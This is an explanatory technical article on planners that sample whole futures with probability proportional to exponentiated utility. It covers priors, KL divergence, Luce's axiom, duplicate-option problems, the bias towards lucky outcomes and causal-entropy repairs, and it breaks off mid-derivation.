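# Planning by sampling histories in proportion to exponentiated utility

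## A planner that samples whole futures

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, planning means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. The usual planner looks for the plan with the highest score and carries it out. Another kind of planner draws one complete future at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the future's score, and then takes the actions it takes in that future. Most of the mathematics for this comes from nineteenth-century physics. However, drawing a future with exactly the right odds seems to require scoring every possible future first.

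Such a planner needs a world model, which is a description of how events follow from one another and from the agent's actions. It is usually a computer program or a trained neural network. The rules of chess are a very small world model, and a traffic simulator is a larger one. Given the present situation and a proposed action, the model must give the probability of each thing that could happen next. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on this family of methods, Levine (2018) writes this probability as p(s′|s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state.

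A chain of such steps forms a history, h, which is a complete course of events from now until some horizon, including everything the agent does. (The usual term in reinforcement learning papers is "trajectory", and physicists say "path".) A history drawn from the model therefore includes a course of action the agent could take.

The utility function U gives each history a number, higher for the histories the agent ranks higher. In much of the literature U is a sum of rewards, one per step, but it can also depend on the history as a whole. U may differ from what the agent's designers wanted. Finally, the temperature T, a positive number in the same units as utility, sets how large a difference in utility must be to affect the sampling much. A lower T favours the best histories more strongly.

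### The rule, and one decision made with it

The planner draws history h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(U(h′)/T), summing over all histories h′.

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718, so every history gets a positive weight, however bad it is. The normalising constant Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one history has exactly T more units of utility than another, it is e times as likely. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and Z. Z is needed to calculate a history's probability, but not to compare two histories, because it cancels in the ratio. Many authors write β for 1/T. Levine leaves out the temperature and uses the size of the rewards to the same effect.

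*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) gives a decision tree small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts at a fork with left, middle and right branches. The left branch leads to another fork, with two endings worth 1 each. The middle branch has one ending, worth 1, and the right branch has one ending, worth 0. Let T be 1.

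The planner first queries the world model, which returns the four histories possible from here. It exponentiates their utilities, giving each of the three good histories a weight of 2.718 and the bad one a weight of 1. The weights add up to Z = 9.155. Dividing by Z turns them into probabilities: 0.297 for each good history and 0.109 for the bad one. The planner then lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point on it. If the point is 0.41, it falls on one of the two left-hand histories, which cover the stretch from 0 to 0.594, so the agent goes left. At the next fork, the agent can keep following the history it drew, or discard it and draw again from those still possible. In a world without chance events, both procedures give the same odds.

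This planner goes left 59% of the time and takes the middle branch 30% of the time, although the best available score is the same on both branches. It goes left more often because it samples whole histories, and two good histories start with a left turn. A more common rule in reinforcement learning picks each action in proportion to the exponential of its expected future reward. Rahme and Adams point out that this rule would treat left and middle alike.

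They also consider histories that can go on forever, for which Z may be infinite. To prevent this, they apply a fixed penalty per step, large enough to outweigh the growth in the number of branches. The problem doesn't arise with a finite horizon and finitely many actions and outcomes.

### Where the proposal comes from

Users of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a good deal of informal work on AI safety, discussed this design in a thread titled "Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust? Why?" The question is whether the things that make an agent safe, especially its utility function, have to withstand a determined search for their weak points, given that the agent's own planner might be the one searching. A participant writing as DaemonicSigil proposed an agent that samples histories by the formula above, with a small T, and later named it ThermodynamicBot.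 In that version, the agent takes one action per episode, possibly from an exponentially large set, and the world model starts from a uniform distribution over the actions. Another participant, cfoster0, objected that an agent cannot sample from this distribution, because the probability of each history depends on the utilities of all the others.

The formula goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, who used it in 1868 for the states of a physical system, with low energy corresponding to high utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, trace its use in the theory of choice from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce through the economist Daniel McFadden. In control and planning, where the alternatives are whole trajectories, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Attias. Levine lists several later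 names for what is basically one framework, including "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" and "KL-divergence control".

### Adding a prior

As written, the rule weighs histories by utility alone. That is reasonable if nothing in the world happens by chance and the agent has no leaning towards some actions over others. Otherwise it goes wrong quickly. A history in which the bus arrives and a history in which a meteorite hits the bus stop would enter the sum as equals, apart from their utilities. The general rule therefore includes a prior, p(h), the probability of the history before utility comes into it:

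P(h) = p(h) exp(U(h)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(h′) exp(U(h′)/T).

This is the target distribution, and the exact planner is an idealised agent that samples from it without error. Ortega and Braun use the same formula for a single choice, where p is the decision-maker's choice probabilities before any weighing of gains and losses. Levine derives it for trajectories, with each trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics of the world times the exponential of its total reward. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, call the result an "exponential tilt" of the original distribution. Because utility only reweights the prior, a history with zero prior probability still has zero probability after the tilt, whatever its utility.

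The rule as first written is the case of a uniform prior. If each of the N histories has p(h) = 1/N, the factor 1/N appears in the numerator and in every term of Z, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Z becomes the average weight of a history instead of the total, which makes it smaller by a factor of N. Economists call the uniform case the logit rule, and *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) recovers it from Ortega and Braun's formula in the same way.

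A lopsided prior can outweigh utility. Suppose the prior in the tree above gives the worthless right-hand history a probability of 0.7 and each of the good ones 0.1. At T = 1, the weights become 0.7 for the bad history and 0.272 for each good one, so the planner goes right 46% of the time, more often than it takes either of the other branches.

In principle, a planner could do without the prior. Since p(h) exp(U(h)/T) equals exp((U(h) + T log p(h))/T), adding T log p(h) to the utility function and dropping the prior gives exactly the same behavior. Levine treats the agent's choice of actions this way, assuming a uniform prior over them because the reward can absorb any other. In practice, it is useful to keep the prior separate because a computer can usually sample from it. Running a simulator forward produces histories at their prior probabilities, while a utility function can only score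 histories that something else supplies.

### How far the planner has moved from its prior

The standard measure of the distance between the target distribution and the prior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖p) = Σ P(h) log(P(h)/p(h)).

The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a certain event has no surprise and an improbable one has a lot. When histories are drawn from P, someone who expected p will on average be more surprised than someone who expected P. The KL divergence is this average difference, which Blumenthal and colleagues call "the excess surprise". For example, if a coin always lands heads, an observer who knows this is never surprised, while one who believes the coin is fair has a surprise of log 2, or about 0.69, at every toss. The divergence is therefore about 0.69 nats per toss, where a nat is the unit used with natural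 logarithms.

The KL divergence also measures how much luck it would take for one distribution to pass for another. Blumenthal and colleagues use Sanov's theorem, which gives the chance that N independent draws from one distribution will look like draws from another. That chance shrinks roughly as exp(−N × KL). For the coin, the formula is exact. A fair coin lands heads on all ten tosses, as the always-heads coin would, with probability exp(−6.93), or 1 in 1,024.

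"Distance" is a loose word here, since the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them, so that the coin is fair and the observer is certain of heads, makes the divergence infinite, because the coin will eventually land tails, an outcome to which the observer gave zero probability.

### Twenty yes-or-no choices

In a toy problem, a plan consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, each with one right answer. Nothing happens by chance, so the plan determines the whole history, and there are 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576, possible histories. U is the number of right choices. One history scores 20 and twenty score 19, but middle scores are the most common, with 184,756 histories scoring exactly 10. The prior is uniform, so a plan drawn from it gets ten choices right on average. A planner that always produced the perfect plan would be 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, nats from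 the prior, which is the maximum for any distribution over these histories.

Z looks like a sum of more than a million terms. To see why it isn't as bad as that, cut the problem down to two choices. There are four histories, with scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unweighted sum (the one without the prior's factor of 1/N) is

1 + e^(1/T) + e^(1/T) + e^(2/T) = (1 + e^(1/T)) × (1 + e^(1/T)).

Each bracket belongs to one choice, with a 1 for getting it wrong and an e^(1/T) for getting it right. Multiplying the brackets out picks one term from each in every possible combination, and each combination is a history. The same thing happens with twenty choices:

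Z = (1 + e^(1/T))^20.

At T = 1 this comes to about 2.55 × 10^11. Including the uniform prior divides it by 1,048,576, so Z is roughly 243,000, which is the average weight of a history.

Such a short formula is unusual, and it is possible here because the utility of a history is a sum of twenty parts, each depending on only one choice. Suppose instead that one choice is whether to travel by train and another is whether to book a parking space. Whether to book parking now depends on whether you take the train, so in general the two choices must share a bracket with four terms, one for each combination. If a third choice depends on both of them, the shared bracket has eight terms. When every choice affects every other in some irregular way, all twenty share one bracket with 1,048,576 terms, which is the original sum again. A computer can still add those up in a moment. With a hundred choices,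 the formula for independent choices takes no more work than before, but the term-by-term sum has about 1.27 × 10^30 terms.

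## What the exact planner does, and why its weights are exponential

Drawing a future at random may look careless next to taking the best plan available, but the exact planner maximizes something too. For a planner that draws each history h with probability q(h), define

J(q) = Σ q(h) U(h) − T × KL(q‖p).

The first term is the expected utility of a history drawn from q. The second subtracts T units of utility for every nat by which q diverges from the prior. The target distribution has the highest J of any distribution over histories. Physicists call -J the free energy.

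### The trade-off behind the exponential

The proof takes a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the target distribution P and rearranging it gives the utility of any history with a nonzero prior:

U(h) = T log Z + T log(P(h)/p(h)).

Putting this into J and cancelling the terms in p(h) leaves

J(q) = T log Z − T × KL(q‖P).

Only the last term depends on q, so J is highest where KL(q‖P) is lowest. A KL divergence is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1:

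−KL(q‖P) = Σ q(h) log(P(h)/q(h)) ≤ Σ q(h) (P(h)/q(h) − 1) ≤ 0.

Since log x equals x − 1 only at x = 1, the divergence is zero only if q and P agree on every history. The target distribution P is therefore the unique maximizer of J, and the maximum is T log Z. A planner that samples from another distribution q has a J that is lower by exactly T × KL(q‖P), so this divergence is a natural measure of an approximation's error.

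In the small decision tree from the first section, with three histories worth 1, one worth 0, a uniform prior and T = 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| How the planner draws | Expected utility | Nats from the prior | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the target distribution | 0.891 | 0.063 | 0.828 |
| From the prior | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Only good histories, equally often | 1.000 | 0.288 | 0.712 |
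| Always the middle branch | 1.000 | 1.386 | −0.386 |

Avoiding the bad history altogether would gain 0.109 of utility, but at this temperature the extra distance from the prior costs about twice that.

### Distance as the cost of thinking

Ortega and Braun argue that a planner should be penalized for departing from its prior because deliberation takes effort. The prior describes what the agent would do without thinking, and the target distribution describes what it does after some thought.

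They derive the size of the charge from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the narrower set given the wider one, it is the same whether the narrowing happens in one step or two, and it is higher for less probable sets. Halving the probability twice must then cost twice as much as halving it once, and in general the cost f must satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for any two probabilities x and y. The only functions that satisfy this and rise as the probability falls are positive multiples of −log x. With T as the multiplier, raising a history's probability from p(h) to P(h) costs T log(P(h)/p(h)), and the average of this over the planner's draws is T × KL(P‖p).

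The formula has a physical counterpart, which introduces the temperature. Squeezing a single gas molecule into a fraction x of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to that temperature times −log x.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, relate the cost to search effort. Their agent draws candidates at random from a large pool until it finds one in a target set. If the target set makes up a fraction x of the pool, the agent needs 1/x draws on average, and the cost is T times the logarithm of that number. In the problem of twenty yes-or-no choices, the agent needs an average of 1,048,576 draws to find the perfect plan. The natural logarithm of that number is 13.9, which is also the divergence in nats between always producing the perfect plan and the prior.

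This is a good measure of effort only when the pool has no structure to exploit. An agent that knew the twenty choices contributed separately to the score could make them one at a time with about twenty comparisons, but its effort under the formula would still be 13.9T. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work.

An agent also risks a regress if it weighs the resources each line of thought would use before pursuing it. That problem is harder than the original one, and solving it uses resources too. Ortega, Braun and colleagues avoid this by leaving resource use out of the agent's reasoning. Their agent looks for the best plan until it runs out of resources, and then has to act on what it has. Ortega and Lee (2014) write in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the interrupted search looks to an outside observer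 like deliberate maximization of J.

Ortega and Lee also show that maximizing J amounts to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses its probabilities, and then the adversary subtracts an amount from each history's utility, incurring a penalty that grows exponentially with the amount subtracted. If the agent committed to one history, the adversary would subtract a large amount from that history's utility, so the agent spreads its probability across histories. In the decision tree, the adversary's best reply to the exact planner is to subtract 0.172 from the utility of each good history and add 0.828 to that of the bad one. Every history then has a net utility of 0.828, so the planner has no reason to prefer any of them.

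### Luce's axiom

An older argument for the exponential relies on a condition on choices and doesn't involve effort. R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as Train (2010) notes in *Logit*. Under IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives an equivalent form: the chance of ordering tea from a full menu must equal the chance of ordering some hot drink from that menu, times the chance of ordering tea from a menu of hot drinks alone. Luce proved that if an agent has some chance of choosing every option, it satisfies IIA exactly when it chooses options in proportion to a fixed weight for each.

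In 1977 Luce called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports that description by proving that the axiom is equivalent to two simpler requirements. First, the set of options the agent might pick must change with the menu as consistently as the picks of a rational agent that never randomizes. Second, the agent must break ties within that set consistently across menus.

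So far the weights could be any positive numbers. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses a slightly stronger condition, under which the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2. The odds of A against B, times the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C. If ψ(d) stands for the odds at a difference of d, then ψ(2) × ψ(1) = ψ(3), and the same must hold for any other pair of differences. If better options are also more likely, the only functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(d/T) for some positive T. The argument needs at least three options, because with two there is no chain of odds to multiply, and other rules also satisfy the condition.

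Pitis also derives the second term of J, in its uniform-prior form, from a further condition that links the probability of choosing an option to the value the menu would lose without it. In ordinary expected-utility theory, a coin toss between two plans is worth the average of the two, so randomizing never adds a bonus. Pitis keeps that principle for chance events but drops it for the agent's own choices. The bonus for randomizing is then the value of being able to choose. Pitis acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the further condition, and that the theorem assumes the value of choosing without explaining it.

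The theorem is about single actions, valued by their expected future reward. The step that produces the exponential also works when the options are whole histories, if we accept IIA for histories. Pitis leaves open whether IIA at each decision implies IIA for whole histories.

IIA makes most sense when the options are distinct. Designers can then add or remove options without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest. A common alternative takes the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options. With two options, this rule favors the better one by 19 to 1, but adding a third that beats both makes the original two equally likely.

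### Behavior an approximation could keep or lose

The formula for the target distribution has several consequences, and an approximate planner could preserve some of them and lose others.

- The odds between two histories are their prior odds times exp(d/T), where d is the difference in their utilities. Histories with equal utility keep their prior proportions.
- Mean utility rises as T falls, unless every possible history has the same utility.
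- A history with zero prior probability never occurs.
- At a very high T the planner draws from the prior. As T approaches zero it draws only the history with the highest utility, or divides its draws among tied histories in proportion to their priors. (If the world involves chance, the highest-scoring history may simply be a lucky one.)
- No other distribution achieves the same mean utility while staying as close to the prior.

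Mean utility rises with β = 1/T at a rate equal to the variance of utility under the current distribution. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives Σ p(h) U(h) exp(βU(h)) / Z, which is the mean utility. Differentiating again gives the mean of U² minus the square of the mean of U, which is the variance. If a planner's draws all score about the same, this variance is small, so the planner gains little from a lower temperature.

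In the twenty-choice problem, a plan drawn from the prior has a mean score of 10 and a variance of 5, so raising β from 0 to 0.1 adds about half a point to the mean. At T = 1, the planner gets each choice right with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and its mean score is 14.6. At T = 0.2, the mean is 19.9 and the variance is 0.13, so raising β by another 0.1 adds about a hundredth of a point.

The last item on the list holds because the exact planner maximizes J. Any distribution with the same mean utility and a smaller divergence from the prior would have a higher J, so none exists. The difference in divergence can be large. At T = 1, the exact planner reaches its mean utility of 14.6 with a divergence of 2.2 nats. Another planner could reach the same mean by producing the perfect plan 46% of the time and a random plan otherwise, but its divergence would be 5.7 nats.

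### Changing the units of utility

In expected-utility theory, U, 2U and 2U + 3 describe the same preferences because they rank every gamble in the same order. Adding 3 to U doesn't affect the exact planner, but doubling U has the same effect as halving T. In the twenty-choice problem at T = 1, doubling U raises the chance of drawing the perfect plan from 0.19% to 7.9%.

Pitis accepts this and concludes that it is meaningless to speak of the right temperature until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. The axioms determine the exponential form but not T, and an observer of the agent's choices can recover only the ratio of utility to temperature. Ortega and colleagues treat T as an exchange rate between utility and information, so changing the units of utility should also change T.

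The reply removes the inconsistency, but the agent now needs to know how much utility a nat is worth, which its preferences among gambles don't determine. One way to set this quantity, T, is to choose a mean utility and derive T from it. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, where the prior is an image generator's own output and the utility is a score for how well an image matches its prompt. They set 1/T to the smallest value at which the mean score reaches a target. For a mean of 18 in the twenty-choice problem, T must be 0.455. If all the scores and the target double, T doubles too and the planner behaves as before.

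### The best history in a crowd

At T = 1 the planner almost never draws the perfect plan, even though no other single plan is as likely. The most common score is 15, which occurs in 20% of draws. The perfect plan is e^5, or 148, times as likely as any particular plan that scores 15, but there are 15,504 such plans. Lowering T to 0.2 raises the perfect plan's share to 87%. Larger problems need lower temperatures. With a thousand choices instead of twenty, the planner would draw the perfect plan only 0.12% of the time at T = 0.2, and T would have to fall to about 0.11 to bring the share back to 87%.

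Defenders can point out that the lost utility is bounded. If h* is the best history, Z is at least p(h*) exp(U(h*)/T), since that is one term in the sum. Mean utility is at least T log Z, so it falls short of U(h*) by at most T log(1/p(h*)). With a uniform prior over N histories this is T log N, and Pitis gives a similar bound for sequences of decisions. The bound is often loose. In the twenty-choice problem at T = 1, it allows a shortfall of 13.9, but the actual shortfall is 5.4.

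On the bounded-rationality reading, this shortfall is intended. Ortega and colleagues argue that always taking the most probable option would exceed the information limit that T represents. At T = 1, each extra nat must gain at least one point to be worthwhile, but always choosing the perfect plan instead of sampling from the target distribution would gain only 5.4 points for another 11.6 nats.

The crowding also depends on how much credit the near misses get. If the perfect plan still scored 20 but every other plan scored 0, the planner at T = 1 would draw the perfect plan 99.8% of the time, because e^20 is far greater than the number of alternatives. Under the original scores, a plan with fifteen right choices is worth three quarters of a perfect one, and if the designers don't believe that, their utility function is wrong.

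### Red bus, blue bus

The planner's response to duplicate options is harder to defend. Suppose it has two equally good options and takes each half the time. If one is listed twice, all three entries get equal weight, so the planner takes the other option only a third of the time, although nothing about the world has changed. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In the usual version, which *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) works through, half of travelers take the car and the rest split evenly between two identical buses, one red and one blue. When the blue bus goes out of service, the formula predicts that two thirds of travelers will take the car, though a sensible forecast would move all the blue bus's riders to the red one.

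Pitis regards this as the main reason not to use the exponential rule. If a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, since equally good replies have equal probabilities at every temperature.

Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, measured the effect in small neural networks that pick from a list of options, such as the likely purpose of a customer's message. In one case the network gave the correct answer, a question about credit card terms, a probability of 0.91. After they added five paraphrases of a wrong answer about finding cash machines, that probability fell to 0.17. Most of the drop occurred because this network reads all the options together, so the paraphrases also changed the options' scores. The wrong answer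 began at about 0.03, and five exact copies of it with unchanged scores would have lowered the correct answer's probability only to 0.79.

Their remedy is to divide each option's weight by an estimate of how many near-copies it has. In a network that scores each option separately, this raised accuracy from 57% to 74% when the list contained five paraphrases of a wrong answer. For exact copies, it fully restores the original probabilities.

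Dividing the weights like this is equivalent to giving the copies a smaller prior, and proponents of the bounded-rationality view can make the same reply. Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option leaves Z unchanged as long as the prior probabilities of the parts add up to the original's. Ortega and Braun make a looser reply, that the prior and even the temperature may change with the set of options. That would protect the rule from any counterexample, but the rule would then predict very little until someone specified how the prior and temperature change.

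Economists more often change the rule itself. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) describes the nested model as two applications of Luce's rule. The traveler first chooses between car and bus, then between the buses. The choice within a group can have a lower temperature than the choice between groups, which reduces the advantage a group gets from having more options. For Pitis's eleven replies, a temperature ten times lower within the group of paraphrases than between groups would cut the paraphrases' combined share from 91% to 56%.

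For a planner that samples histories, the copies are futures that differ only in some detail nobody cares about. If the detail is a matter of chance, the world model divides the probability between them. For example, a coin toss that affects nothing splits a history into two, each with half the prior probability. The agent's own actions don't come with such probabilities. In the decision tree, the planner went left 59% of the time because the left branch had two good endings and every ending in the tree had the same prior. If each branch instead has a prior of one third, and the two left-hand endings share theirs, the planner goes left 42% of the time, middle 42% and right 16%. The first prior is suitable if the two left-hand endings are different achievements, and the second if they are the same achievement listed twice. The exponential rule works with either, so whoever writes the prior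 has to choose.

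## Why weighting histories rewards lucky outcomes

Chance events can harm the exact planner only when they affect utility. The target distribution raises the probability of every high-scoring history, whether the high score comes from the agent's good actions or from luck, which the agent can't control.

Suppose the agent makes one choice, a, and chance then settles the outcome. Three rules for choosing look much alike on paper:

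- The utility-only rule weights each history by exp(U/T). This is the formula DaemonicSigil wrote down.
- The target distribution weights each history by p(h) exp(U/T), where p(h) includes the world model's probability for the outcome.
- The expected-utility rule weights each action, not each history, by p(a) exp(E[U|a]/T), where E[U|a] is the average utility of the action's outcomes at their true probabilities.

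Now let the agent choose between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is worth 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. T is 1, and the prior gives each action a probability of one half. The table leaves out this common factor.

| Rule | Weight of the safe action | Weight of the gamble | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-only | 2.718 | 22,027 | 99.99% |
| Target distribution | 2.718 | 1,102 | 99.8% |
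| Expected-utility | 2.718 | 1.649 | 38% |

The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, half that of the safe action, yet a planner that samples from the target distribution almost always takes it. The gamble pays off in 99.9% of the sampled histories that include it. The sampled histories have an average utility of 9.97, but acting on them earns an average of 0.50. This is wishful thinking, because the planner prefers an action when a lucky outcome has high utility, even if the action's expected utility is low.

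### The price of luck

Adding up the weights of all the histories that begin with action a gives p(a) E[exp(U/T)|a]. The target distribution therefore treats the action as if it were worth

T log E[exp(U/T)|a].

For the gamble this comes to 7.0, which is roughly the prize of 10 minus 3.0, the value of T log(1/0.05). In effect, the planner subtracts T from the prize for each nat of improbability. For a one-in-a-million event it subtracts only 13.8T, so a large enough prize makes almost any long shot attractive.

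Lowering T, which in the previous section brought the planner closer to the best history, also reduces the penalty for relying on unlikely good outcomes. At T = 0.1 the planner values the gamble at 9.7, and as T approaches zero it values each action by its best possible outcome. Raising T above about 7.3 makes the safe action the more likely choice, but at such high values utility has little effect on what the planner chooses. At T = 10 it chooses the safe action only 50.4% of the time.

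This is consistent with the proof that the target distribution maximizes J, the expected utility minus T times the divergence from the prior. The maximum is over all distributions over histories, including those in which a one-in-twenty gamble nearly always succeeds. The divergence has two parts, one for the agent's actions and one for the outcomes given those actions, and both are multiplied by T. Levine interprets this as an agent that can control the dynamics of the world as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. Such an agent would remove the unlikely but terrible outcomes of its risky actions. A real agent can't do this, and Levine warns that the resulting policies "can lead to disastrously bad outcomes".

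When outcomes are certain, each action leads to only one history, so the weighting has no lucky outcomes to favor. The average of the exponentiated utility then equals the exponential of the average utility, and the three rules agree if the prior over actions is uniform.

### A taste for randomness

As with the bus and the meteorite, the utility-only rule ignores the probabilities of outcomes when it counts them. For example, a planner might choose between a safe action worth 1 and an action that leads to one of a hundred outcomes, all worth 0. At T = 1, the hundred worthless histories have a combined weight of 100, against 2.718 for the safe one, so the planner takes the worthless action 97% of the time. Under the target distribution, the probabilities of the hundred outcomes sum to 1, so their combined weight is also 1.

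Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, encountered a version of this problem in an online discussion. He explained preferences by matching a utility function over possible worlds, U(w), with the distribution P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)). Each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more likely for someone who mildly wants paperclips, and twice as likely for someone who really wants them. He added that maximizing expected log probability under P is the same as maximizing expected utility.

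Another participant answered with a counterexample. Two possible worlds have utilities of 0.001 and 0. Action A leads to the better world with probability 0.99, and action B does so with probability 0.5, so A has the higher expected utility. However, the utilities are so close that P gives the two worlds almost equal probability. If we draw worlds from P and average the log probability that each action gives them, A gets −2.31 and B gets −0.69, so B scores higher.

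Christiano's sentence is still correct because it averages log P over the worlds an action produces, not the other way round. The participant acknowledged that this order favors A but objected that inference doesn't normally work that way. The objection does hold against a planner that tries to make the future resemble P. Even with the order reversed, minimizing the KL divergence means maximizing expected utility plus the outcome's entropy, or average surprise. B scores 0.694 on that measure and A scores 0.057, because B's randomness adds far more to its score than A's utility advantage of about 0.0005 adds to A's.

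Christiano agreed that the formulation favored actions that generate a lot of entropy. He wrote that one really wants the causal entropy of one's actions, which probably means weighting each sequence of actions by the exponential of its expected utility.

### The Cartesian hack

DaemonicSigil's proposal starts with a uniform distribution over actions, which might seem to deal with luck. This distribution avoids a circularity, since a world model that covers everything has to predict the same decision the agent is using it to make. DaemonicSigil calls it a "Cartesian hack" because it treats the agent as if it stood outside the world. Since the agent makes only one decision, the model can treat any physical traces of its deliberation as thermal noise.

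The hack sets p(a), the prior over actions, but it doesn't stop the planner from tilting the probabilities of the outcomes that follow. The gamble above already includes the hack. The prior gave each action a probability of one half, and the planner still gambled. The small T in the proposal makes the problem worse.

### What the agent will know when it acts

With more than one decision, a planner can also misjudge what the agent will know. Suppose the agent can take 0.7 for certain, or play a game in which it names the result of a coin toss and scores 1 if it is right. The game is worth 1 if the agent sees the coin before answering, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The table shows how often a planner plays at T = 0.1, with a prior split evenly between playing and not playing, and then between heads and tails.

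| Rule | Coin hidden | Coin shown |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 91% | 91% |
| Exponential of expected utility, for each fixed sequence of actions | 12% | 12% |
| Causal entropy | 12% | 91% |

The target distribution is the same for both games because they contain the same histories with the same prior probabilities, and half of these histories have a correct answer. Read literally, Christiano's formula has the opposite fault. It scores "play, then say heads" as a fixed plan, which is worth 0.5 even if the agent will see the coin. Only the rule based on causal entropy values both games correctly.

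Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, found the first of these mistakes in published planning methods. In one example, Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. She scores 1 for avoiding him and 0 otherwise. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. An existing method conditions her choice on a single sample of Bob's, so she chooses as though she already knew his location. The method sends her to the second bar only 55% of the time and predicts a reward of 1, but choosing that way would earn her 0.505 on average.

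### Causal entropy and Levine's repair

The definition of causal entropy goes back to Kramer in 1998. In 2010 Brian Ziebart applied it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior, to repair an earlier method that had trouble with random environments. Causal entropy is the sum, over time steps, of the entropy of each action given everything that has happened so far:

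H(actions ‖ states) = Σ H(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_(t−1)).

Each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. The ordinary entropy of a whole history also includes terms for how unpredictable the next state is, so maximizing that entropy biases the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted terms "bonus entropy" and notes that dropping them stops the agent from seeking random parts of the environment. When the dynamics are deterministic, these terms are zero, so Ziebart's two methods coincide (*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

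A planner that maximizes expected utility plus T times the causal entropy follows the expected-utility rule when it has a single choice and a uniform prior. For longer problems in which utility is a sum of rewards, it can work backwards from the last step. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there. Weighting histories by the target distribution leads to

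Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + T log E[exp(V(s′)/T)],

where r is the reward and the average is over the next state s′. The causal version replaces the second term with a plain average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

In both versions, V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), where the sum is over actions, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). The exponential still applies to the agent's choices, but no longer to events the agent doesn't control.

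Levine reaches the same equations from the target distribution. He considers only distributions in which every state follows from the previous one with its true probability, so only the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can vary. Among these, he looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the target. Statisticians call this structured variational inference.

The restriction makes a large difference in the gamble example. The target distribution has a J of 6.31, while the best distribution the agent can achieve has a J of 0.78. At T = 1, the difference in J equals the divergence between the two distributions, so even the best achievable distribution is 5.5 nats from the target. A sampler that came much closer than that would plan worse.

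Some papers dispute the foundations of this method. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) argues that taking the known constraints into account in time order needs its own justification, which Ziebart and colleagues never gave. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) criticizes Levine's approach on more practical grounds. Levine's model attaches to each step an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", with probability exp(r), and then conditions on all these events happening. The 2023 paper calls the choice of exp(r) arbitrary. It also says that the resulting probabilities have nothing to do with the true chance that an action is optimal, and that agents relying on them can need exponential time to solve even small problems. That criticism concerns agents that must learn how an unknown environment works, so it matters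 less for a planner that already has a good world model.

### Averaging several outcomes

The backward calculation requires a value for every state. A sampler would instead draw an action, run the world model forward and weight the result. Drawing one outcome per action and weighting it by exp(U/T) gives the target distribution, including its bias toward actions that could have lucky outcomes. An obvious way to reduce this bias is to draw n outcomes for each action and weight the action by the exponential of their average utility.

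At T = 1, the average weight is then E[exp(U/n)] raised to the power n, so the planner values the gamble at n log E[exp(U/n)]. This is 7.0 for one sample, 4.2 for two and 0.82 for ten. The planner favors the safe action only when n is at least eight. With a hundred samples, it values the gamble at 0.52 instead of its expected utility of 0.5. The error is roughly the variance of utility divided by 2n, and no finite n removes it.

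An online discussion of planning queries produced an exact method for utilities that are never negative. It uses a random number of samples:

1. Draw an action a from the prior.
2. Draw a number n from the Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives n the probability e^(−1)/n!.
3. Draw n outcomes of the action from the world model.
4. Multiply their utilities together and use the product as the action's weight. If n is 0, the weight is 1.

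To see why this works, write m for the action's expected utility. The outcomes are independent, so for a given n the product averages m^n. Averaging over n gives

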